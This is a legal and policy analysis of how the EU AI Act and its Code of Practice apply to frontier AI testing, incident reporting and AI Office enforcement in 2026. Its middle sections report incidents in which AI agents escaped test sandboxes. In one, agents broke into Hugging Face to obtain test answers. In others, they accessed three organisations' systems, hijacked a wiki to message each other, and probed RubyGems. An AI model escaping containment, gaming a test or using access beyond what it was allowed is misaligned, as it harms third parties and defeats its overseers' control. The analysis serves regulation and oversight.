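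*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a website that sorts benchmark results by the systemic risks named in the Code. Users can see which tests produced a score and change how the site combines them. The paper also cites earlier work by Prandi and colleagues, who matched questions in existing benchmarks to the Code and found large gaps in coverage. A company can therefore report many good scores and still have little evidence about some of the risks it is supposed to assess.

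#### Who counts as an independent evaluator

Outside tests could make up for some of these weaknesses, but only if the evaluators are competent and free to criticise. The Code requires them to have expertise and good information security, and to be independent of the company financially, operationally and in their management. Until 2026, companies had little official guidance on how to apply those criteria.

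The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. On 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, whom it chose mainly for their experience in testing models or their research on governance. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a page of 21 October 2026 that introduces the workshop report, the response was positive, but participants raised questions and some concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system, including the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its position is provisional.

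This brings the Code closer to product law, where authorities already vet notified bodies. Financial independence is difficult in both systems because the company being examined often pays the examiner. It may be harder for evaluators of AI models, since a few developers could provide most of their income. A public score would at least make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator and call it independent.

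The Code calls for evaluators to have "adequate" access to a model but does not define how much access is adequate in each case. Evaluators who can study a model's internal workings and test it without safeguards are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that does not exist. But wider access also gives more people a chance to leak or steal the model.

The evaluators' task is also limited to testing the model. The company itself reviews each year whether it has kept to its framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should also rigorously assess companies' safety and security practices. An outside auditor could check, for example, whether managers delayed a release when the framework required it, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

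### A trial of assessment before release

The AI Office could run a trial to find out whether the Code protects people as well as assessment before sale would. For every leading model released over two years, a panel of outside experts would receive the company's report a few weeks before release, repeat the most important tests and record whether it would have allowed the model onto the market. The panel's decisions would stay secret and have no legal effect. Companies would have to agree to take part, since the Code does not require them to submit their reports that early.

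The AI Office could then compare the panel's decisions with what happened. If the panel would have approved nearly every model, and its test results agreed with the companies' own, formal approval would add little but delay. If it would have refused several models that later caused serious incidents, or whose makers had to strengthen the safeguards soon after release, the EU would have a good argument for giving an outside body the power to refuse approval. Catastrophes are rare, so two years without one would prove little by themselves. The trial should also count near misses and dangerous abilities that the companies' testers had overlooked.

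Conformity assessment needs a similar check. Once the high-risk rules apply, national authorities could retest a random sample of hiring tools that their makers had assessed themselves. If many failed, even a mediocre Code could work better than self-assessment.

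## Whether the rules reach a model before it is released

Under the Code of Practice, companies test advanced models before release, using the version with the fewest safeguards. In 2026 some of these tests went wrong and affected outsiders. Ordinary product law would not cover such an accident. If a prototype toy catches fire in the workshop, workplace-safety rules may apply, but toy-safety law applies only once the company puts the toy on sale. Lawyers and EU officials disagree about whether the AI Act applies to general-purpose models before release.

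### What happened in 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, adds that the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. Hugging Face informed law enforcement but could not tell whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said models it was testing had left their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

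OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that its researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents being tested ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. They broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

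The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic on 30 July, reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests involving another firm's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, one for each incident, though early accounts often mentioned a single model. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April, and told the organisations on 27 July. All three models had treated the real systems as part of the simulation.

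Outside researchers discovered two more incidents. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In May, other OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The researchers who revealed this in September said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

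| Incident | Models or agents | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Yes |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | Anthropic informed EU officials |
| German wiki, spring | OpenAI agents | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI agents | No formal report as of 18 September |

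The entry for Anthropic comes from JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), which does not specify whether Anthropic filed a formal incident report or only told officials what had happened.

### The argument that the Act does not apply

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Both companies were testing, and each used at least one unreleased model. Article 3(63) leads to the same result because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

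Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, combines this exclusion with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market". It concludes that a company that never supplies a model to anyone is not its provider, so nobody has Chapter V duties for that model, but it accepts that the definitions leave real room for interpretation.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, an expert at the think tank cep, applies the same reasoning to the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) and concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion probably falls outside that duty. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

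Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers the exemption for testing very clear. He told Euronews, in comments reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. The Act's definitions support him, since putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or for the provider's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, and breaking into that company was not their intended purpose.

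This argument is strong for a model that its developer never means to release, but weaker for one on its way to the market, because the Act often imposes duties on a "provider" before release. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, must finish its conformity assessment before the first sale. Article 52 also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B under that rule, it would have crossed the computing threshold on about day 18 of its 67 days of training and would have had to notify the Commission by about day 32, with about half of the training left. This early notice would be pointless if a company became a provider only by releasing its model.

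OpenAI could also try to rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. But a commercial developer would struggle to show that research was the only purpose, because it normally uses what it learns from a research model in its products.

### The argument that it does

#### Risks from development

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess systemic risks, including those from a model's development. Under the preamble, companies should evaluate these models, particularly before first placing them on the market. Legislators therefore had the period before release in mind. A company that waited until release to consider development risks would be too late to prevent many of them.

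However, Article 55(1)(b) applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so the exclusions in the definitions still apply. The provision most naturally covers the development of a model that the company later releases. If a model causes an accident in testing and the company then releases it, the Commission can ask whether the company had managed the risk properly. If the company abandons the model after the accident, the provision may never apply. That would be perverse, because the models a company considers too dangerous to release would escape the rules.

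#### One life cycle, one model

The Commission's 2025 guidelines address this problem by treating a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge amount of data. Anything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same life cycle and does not create a new model.

If OpenAI made its unreleased model by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, the two would legally be one model under the guidelines. The exemption for models before release would then no longer apply if OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market. If the unreleased model came from a new pre-training run, it would be a separate model and the exemption might still apply. OpenAI's training records would show how it made the model, and the Commission can demand records when it checks compliance.

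According to the Huxiu commentary, companies rarely train leading models from scratch and usually improve existing ones through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If so, the guidelines bring many unreleased models under the Act. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court might doubt that a much more capable model is still the one its maker released a year earlier. The approach could also help companies, since a developer that keeps building on a model it released before August 2025 could argue that it has until August 2027 to comply.

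#### The released model in the test

A simpler argument applies in the Hugging Face case, because one of the two models was a product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a comment from an association of smaller technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe and that its provider must secure it and report serious incidents. DW, the German broadcaster, reported on 22 July that GPT-5.6 had launched earlier that month, so the argument works best if the European launch came before the intrusion.

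OpenAI could argue that it was testing an unusual version without the normal safety classifiers. That argument is weak if the classifiers are separate components, because under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, switching them off changes the system but not the model.

OpenAI has a better answer on causation. According to The Next Web, the company said an internal research model it had never released was mainly responsible. The duty to report could still apply if GPT-5.6 Sol contributed significantly, but a future test might involve only unreleased models.

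For Anthropic, the same argument depends on whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were on the EU market when each test took place. It would not cover the incident caused by the internal research model.

#### The Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, whose safety chapter covers a model's entire life cycle. They have promised to manage risk from training onwards, so the AI Office could reasonably ask them about an accident during testing.

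But the Code cannot extend the Act, and it does not bind companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta. Huxiu lists Meta's model Muse Spark among those that broke into outside systems during tests.

#### An escape that affects the market

A Commission official gave Euronews a different argument, which Bot Mutiny also reproduces. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened at Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incident had affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

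The comparison makes sense as policy, since a virus is just as dangerous if a laboratory releases it by accident. As a reading of the Act, however, it is the weakest of these arguments. An effect on the market helps to determine whether a risk is systemic under Article 3(65), but it does not show that anyone placed the model on the market, which requires supplying it.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may offer a stronger basis for applying the Act before release. An agent inside another company's computers is no longer in a simulation. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather reliable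 data and check that the system complies with the Act. An accident does not fit that description well. Even if Article 2(8) no longer applied, the Commission would still have to show that the developer was a provider with duties under Chapter V.

Some laws, such as those against hacking, apply in any case. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, alleging a violation of California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such laws can deal with the damage after a breach, but they do not require a developer to assess the risk beforehand or tell the AI Office what it has learned.

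### Models that companies use only internally

A company can also use an unreleased model itself, for example to write software, analyse experiments or help train the next model. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. Their internal models will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and may have fewer safeguards. If unreleased models speed up AI research, the gap in capability may grow. The AI Office is following this development. In November it gave an advisory body an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

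The Act's preamble exempts purely internal use unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

Whether the rules apply to an unreleased model depends on how the company uses it. If the company relies on the model to run or maintain a service it sells in the EU, the model may well be essential to that service, and the rules can apply. A test that only measures the model's abilities seems less essential, because the company could sell its existing products without it. Using the model to train its successor falls somewhere in between, since the company will need the successor for future products but not for current ones.

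The effect on people's rights could matter more after an accident. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it was still checking whether the agent had reached data belonging to partners or customers. If the agent had exposed personal data of people in the EU, the use would have affected their rights and would no longer have been purely internal. However, a recital helps to interpret the law but cannot create a duty by itself. It would also be odd if the rules for a model depended on what data it found during an intrusion.

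Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the Commission's case-by-case approach gives too little legal certainty. He told MLex that the risk appears when the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public. He thinks the Act should be enough to regulate the most advanced models, but would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped ones.

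### Which incidents a company must report

Even when the Act applies, a company has to report only serious incidents. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The definition in Article 3(49), as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers only incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead directly or indirectly to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

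Agents fit the word "system" more easily than stolen weights do. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. A malfunctioning agent can therefore meet that part of the definition.

The harm is harder to establish. Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a website for AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. A report would have to be based on either a breach of data-protection law or serious harm to property, which might include the cost of repairing compromised systems. The Code makes it easier to decide whether to report because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

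#### Hugging Face and the incidents after it

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting, If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

That conclusion is plausible because the Hugging Face test included a model that OpenAI was selling, and the intrusion had a victim that noticed it and made it public. If OpenAI repeated the test with only a research model, and the agents got out but did no clear damage, the exemption for testing and the definition of a serious incident would both count against a duty to report. OpenAI's notification does not prove that such a duty existed, because a cautious company may report an incident when it is unsure whether it has to.

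The RubyGems incident may be an example of this kind. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no formal report, which a Commission spokesperson confirmed. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting, although the headline presents the lack of a report as a failure to follow EU rules. If the agents only retrieved public information, there was probably nothing serious to report. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the attempt was a near miss, and the definition covers only incidents that lead to harm.

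It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident, because press accounts conflict. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, wrote that the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that there was a report but would not give its date. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both seem to rely on the same remarks, in which Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". PYMNTS, which also relays Reuters, presents the remarks as a general explanation of what regulators expect from reports, which would be consistent with either account.

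The Next Web also points out that none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies to the wiki case, because nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Yet a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know that agents had taken over a website and used it to communicate for two months. Under the present definition, an authority is most likely to hear about such behaviour after it has become harmful.

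Reporting laws elsewhere have similar gaps. In July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena show that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face incident meets all the conditions.

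At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what, when and how to report, and that governments are demanding change. In September, OpenAI published its own internal framework for reporting incidents. The framework may lead to earlier disclosures, but OpenAI can change it.

### Three ways to settle the law

#### A court ruling

A ruling from the Court of Justice would most likely come after the Commission fined a company over an incident during testing and the company challenged the decision. The AI Office has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, so such a dispute is possible.

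A ruling would create no extra work for most researchers, but it could take years, and until then developers would have to choose between over-reporting and risking a fine. The Commission would also have to choose its case carefully. If the Court ruled on the Hugging Face incident, it might base its decision entirely on GPT-5.6 Sol being on the market and leave open whether the rules apply to unreleased models. If it instead upheld a broad exemption for testing, the Commission would lose even the uncertain power it now claims.

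#### Guidelines or a revised Code

The Commission could explain its position much sooner. Küsters recommends that it use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-release tests. Lagodinsky also wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption.

Guidelines would be useful if they covered when a further-trained model is still the same model, when internal use is essential to a service, and whether an escape ends the exemption for testing. They could also include examples of reportable incidents. This would burden developers with little more than some extra paperwork, and would barely affect academics if the guidelines dealt only with models that have systemic risk.

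They would not bind a court, however, and the Commission cannot use them to remove an exemption that legislators adopted. A revised Code could require reports of near misses, but only from companies that sign it. If the revision made the Code much more demanding, some signatories might withdraw.

#### An amendment

Legislators could remove the doubt by amending the Act. The 2026 amendment took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, which was quick for EU legislation. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (European Parliament, *Semplificazione dell'attuazione di regole armonizzate sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). The approaching start of the high-risk rules put pressure on everyone to agree, but an amendment on testing would have no such deadline.

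Deleting Article 2(8) would be the simplest change but also the most harmful to research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act already creates legal risks for academics who publish code and models alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Without Article 2(8), a start-up or university developing an ordinary medical or hiring tool for later sale might also have to worry about the high-risk rules while still trying out ideas. The separate exemption for purely scientific research would protect only some of these developers.

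Another option is to apply Article 55 from the start of training to every model above the computing threshold, whether or not its developer plans to release it. This would affect few organisations, since Epoch AI's list of such models names only twelve companies. But those companies would have to assess models that are still changing, share sensitive information about products that competitors do not know exist, and perhaps delay experiments. American state laws already take a few steps in this direction. According to Huxiu, California requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, and Illinois requires yearly outside audits, although the main disclosure duties in both states begin only when a company deploys a model.

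A narrower amendment would cover only incidents. Any company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market would have to report when one of its models, released or not, acted without permission on systems outside the test environment. The duty would apply even if nobody was harmed. The company's presence on the market would give the EU a reason to regulate it, even when the model involved was unreleased. University researchers would be unaffected.

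Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to make reporting less burdensome. A company could send a short notice first and a full report after it had dealt with the problem, while less urgent information could go into periodic reports. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets. They also warn that if a duty applies only when a company assesses risk, the company may do fewer or less rigorous assessments unless the law sets minimum requirements. The narrow amendment would have a similar problem, because a company that did not monitor its tests would find fewer incidents to report. The Code's testing requirements reduce this problem only for signatories.

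Of these options, the narrow amendment seems best, with guidelines in place until legislators can adopt it. It would give the AI Office the information it most lacks without bringing ordinary research under product law. But it would still depend on companies noticing what their models do, and outsiders revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones. A similar body for AI would need its own experts and access to companies' records, which would cost more than a reporting duty, but it could investigate incidents that a company had missed or had chosen not to classify as serious.

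## What the AI Office has done with its powers

In the four months after its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office sent two known rounds of information requests to model makers. Press reports in early December suggested that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic were close, but by 6 December the Commission had not announced any.

News reports have called both information requests and formal proceedings an "investigation". But an information request is a list of questions that a company has to answer, while formal proceedings are a case against a particular company that may end in a fine.

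### Requests in August and October

On 31 July 2026, the European Commission presented a tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for complaints about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises (press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the office's lead scientific adviser.

The office first used its new powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed this in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

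- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the office had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months, so a company could apparently avoid formal questions by cooperating with the office informally.

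Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. These companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not replied to informal questions about copyright.

Reuters gave a different account in October, reporting that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security, and only later about copyright (carried in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). Euractiv's version seems more likely, because the security duties in Article 55 apply to far fewer companies.

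Virkkunen also told Reuters that Chinese developers had received requests. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed the Code of Practice, so formal questions may be the office's main way of learning how such companies manage risk.

On 9 October she told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

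She did not name any company in Dublin either, but Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their agents' intrusions into other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

The Commission confirmed these requests on 25 November. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists three subjects: every time a model breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The panel had contributed questions after its meeting on 9 October. Euronews reported the requests on 14 October, so the panel either did so within five days or helped with a later set of questions.

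Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that these could open in December or January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

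### From a request to a fine

Any proceedings would follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that entered into force on 10 August. The steps below make up the full procedure, but the Commission does not have to take all of them. It may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, and it can fine a company for breaking the Act without first testing a model or ordering any measures.

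#### The answers

OpenAI and Anthropic must answer the requests correctly and completely. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer alone, which would be much easier to prove than a failure to assess risk. If a company does not answer at all, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company, as Euractiv explains.

The October requests also could lead to evaluations of the companies' models. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered through formal requests is insufficient. Gaps in documents that the companies had volunteered would not have met that condition.

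#### The evaluation

The AI Office can test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, without first sending a request.

The procedural rules allow deeper access than the Act specifies. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. In the Hugging Face case, evaluators could repeat OpenAI's hacking test in a sealed environment, with the same safety classifiers switched off, and see how readily the models look for a way out. They would learn more about the models than about the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox. To understand that weakness, they would need to examine the infrastructure and the company's records.

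The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators directly, but it normally finds other experts through an open call. It must consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but awkward, because many of the people with the most experience testing leading models gained it by working for the developers.

#### Dialogue and commitments

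In a structured dialogue before any order, OpenAI could, for example, offer to run hacking tests only on computers without an internet connection. The Commission could then make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

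#### Orders

If the dialogue fails, the Commission can order measures. The compliance clause in Springlex's 2024 text of *Article 93 Power to request measures* covers Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not Article 55. The Commission can therefore demand a missing copyright policy at once, but it has to evaluate a model before it can order better safeguards against a systemic risk.

The procedural rules partly fill this gap with interim measures. In urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the European Commission can act before it opens proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market, if the evidence suggests at first sight that a company has broken the Act. A company might challenge this power in court, because the Act authorises the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards, and a sales ban is arguably more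 than that. A ban would also do little about a model that escapes from a laboratory before anyone sells it.

#### Proceedings, findings and the fine

After opening proceedings, the Commission investigates and then either closes the case or sends the company preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply to the findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may see the documents cited against it, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, but they may not show it to the company.

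The Commission may close the case by a formal decision and can reopen it later if, for example, the company's information proves misleading. A fine requires intent or negligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend their agents to attack anyone, so the Commission would have to prove negligence by showing what a careful developer would have done differently, such as checking that a test environment had no route to the internet.

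Another difficulty is that the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the power to fine took effect. The companies' duties had applied for a year by then, but a company could argue that it cannot receive a penalty that did not exist when it acted. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a company over a fault that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk-assessment procedure. This may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed.

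The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, so it is under little time pressure. Each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

#### Court review

The company can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The limitation period stops running while a case is pending, so a company cannot make it expire by litigating slowly.

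### How large a fine could be

Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes a convenient example because it publishes its accounts, although nothing suggests that it faces a fine. It reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024:

3% × $350 billion = $10.5 billion

At that year's exchange rates, this is a little under €10 billion, consistent with Christoph's estimate of more than €9 billion. The maximum is half the 6% that applies to online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

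The calculation uses the financial year before the decision, so for a company that grows quickly, a slower procedure means a higher ceiling.

Reuters gave the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that figure applies to practices the Act bans. Christoph mentions a lower maximum of 1% for companies that ignore a request or refuse access, but in the text published by the European Commission, the 3% maximum covers those cases too.

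### Forty people and sixty advisers

The New York Times reported on 27 September that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. The article, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), drew on more than 20 interviews and described the Act as a cautionary tale. Fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, according to the article, and shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

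The Commission does not dispute the number. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had already told Parliament the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit. She added that most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. That background suits the present cases well. A Commission page on the office's structure lists a separate unit for regulation and compliance, so the safety unit does not have to do all the legal work.

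Even so, 40 is a small number. Divided equally among the twelve companies that Epoch AI lists above the computing threshold, it comes to three or four people per company. The European Central Bank has well over 1,000 staff to supervise just over 100 large banks, with help from national supervisors. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office also became responsible for many AI systems in August, when its exclusive power over systems built by model makers took effect.

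#### What the scientific panel adds

The panel could make up for part of the shortage. The European Commission appointed its 60 independent members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

Besides writing questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and whether people will still be able to monitor models. On 23 November it began planning its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission mentions no formal alert in its accounts of these meetings, although the July incidents look like the kind of event for which legislators created the power to issue one.

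The members know the subject well, and some helped write the rules. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, for example, led the work on the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. If the office asks them whether a company has followed that chapter, they can explain what its writers intended but may be slow to notice its faults. Members also have other jobs. They can suggest what to ask a company, but the office's own staff have to read the answers, decide what they prove and defend the decision in court.

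#### Voss's criticism and Virkkunen's reply

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and a party colleague of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has openly accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI, according to Uuk's summary of his remarks. He said that its working methods did not suit such fast changes, that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI.

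Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the existing rules can deal with AI systems that escape control. She argued that legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring, and that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle.

Voss and Virkkunen could both be right, since Voss was criticising the Commission's work and Virkkunen was defending the text of the law. But her statement about the whole life cycle is hard to reconcile with what a Commission official told Euronews, that the Act would not be enforced during testing unless a model escaped. So far the office has asked mostly about general practice, and a company can answer without conceding that the Act covers its experiments. Virkkunen's claim will remain untested until the Commission bases a decision on it.

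Voss's complaint about the office's speed seems a little harsh. The office sent its first requests in August, when Brussels is usually quiet, within four weeks of getting its powers. Some of the incidents date from the spring, but until August the office could only ask companies to provide information voluntarily.

### The national authorities

The product-safety side of the Act has a much shorter enforcement record, mainly because there is less to enforce. Until the high-risk rules apply, national authorities can act only on banned practices and breaches of the transparency duties, such as when a company runs a chatbot on another firm's model and does not tell customers they are talking to a machine. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

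Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Italy did so in September 2025, with a law that gave market surveillance to its national cybersecurity agency. Other states seem to have taken longer, because on 31 July 2026 the European Commission still wrote that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources. It did not say how many had done so.

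The delay to the high-risk rules gives the remaining states time to catch up but also reduces the pressure on them to do so. A national authority with few cases will find it hard to justify recruiting staff who can examine a hiring tool for bias, yet it will need them as soon as the rules apply. The AI Office will face its first difficult cases earlier, but it will have had four months of practice and can consult a panel of experts.

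### Product inspection or the supervision of large firms

Product inspectors usually start with a product, such as a toy from a shop, and may never have dealt with its maker. Bank supervisors deal with the same few companies for years and spend much of their time examining how those companies control their own risks. The Commission's supervision of the largest online platforms is similar to bank supervision.

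So far the AI Office has worked mostly like a platform supervisor. It chose a few large companies and asked about their internal practices, without singling out a faulty model. It left alone some companies that were already talking to it, which a product-safety inspector would have no reason to do. Even in the October requests, which concerned particular accidents, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment.

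The copyright requests are closer to product law. As with a technical file, the office can check whether a training summary exists, and it pursued the companies that had not produced one.

The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the Commission regularly uses information requests to examine one subject across several companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counts four such requests on the protection of minors in October 2025, with recipients including YouTube, Snapchat and the app stores of Apple and Google. The Commission opens formal proceedings when it has more specific suspicions, as it did against four pornography sites in May 2025. The August questions under the AI Act resemble the DSA information requests, and the reported plans for OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the formal proceedings.

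The pace is similar too. The DSA's main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, that December. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X for the first time in December 2025, by €120 million. If it opened a case against OpenAI this winter and took as long, it would reach a decision around the end of 2028. The models involved would probably be long out of use by then.

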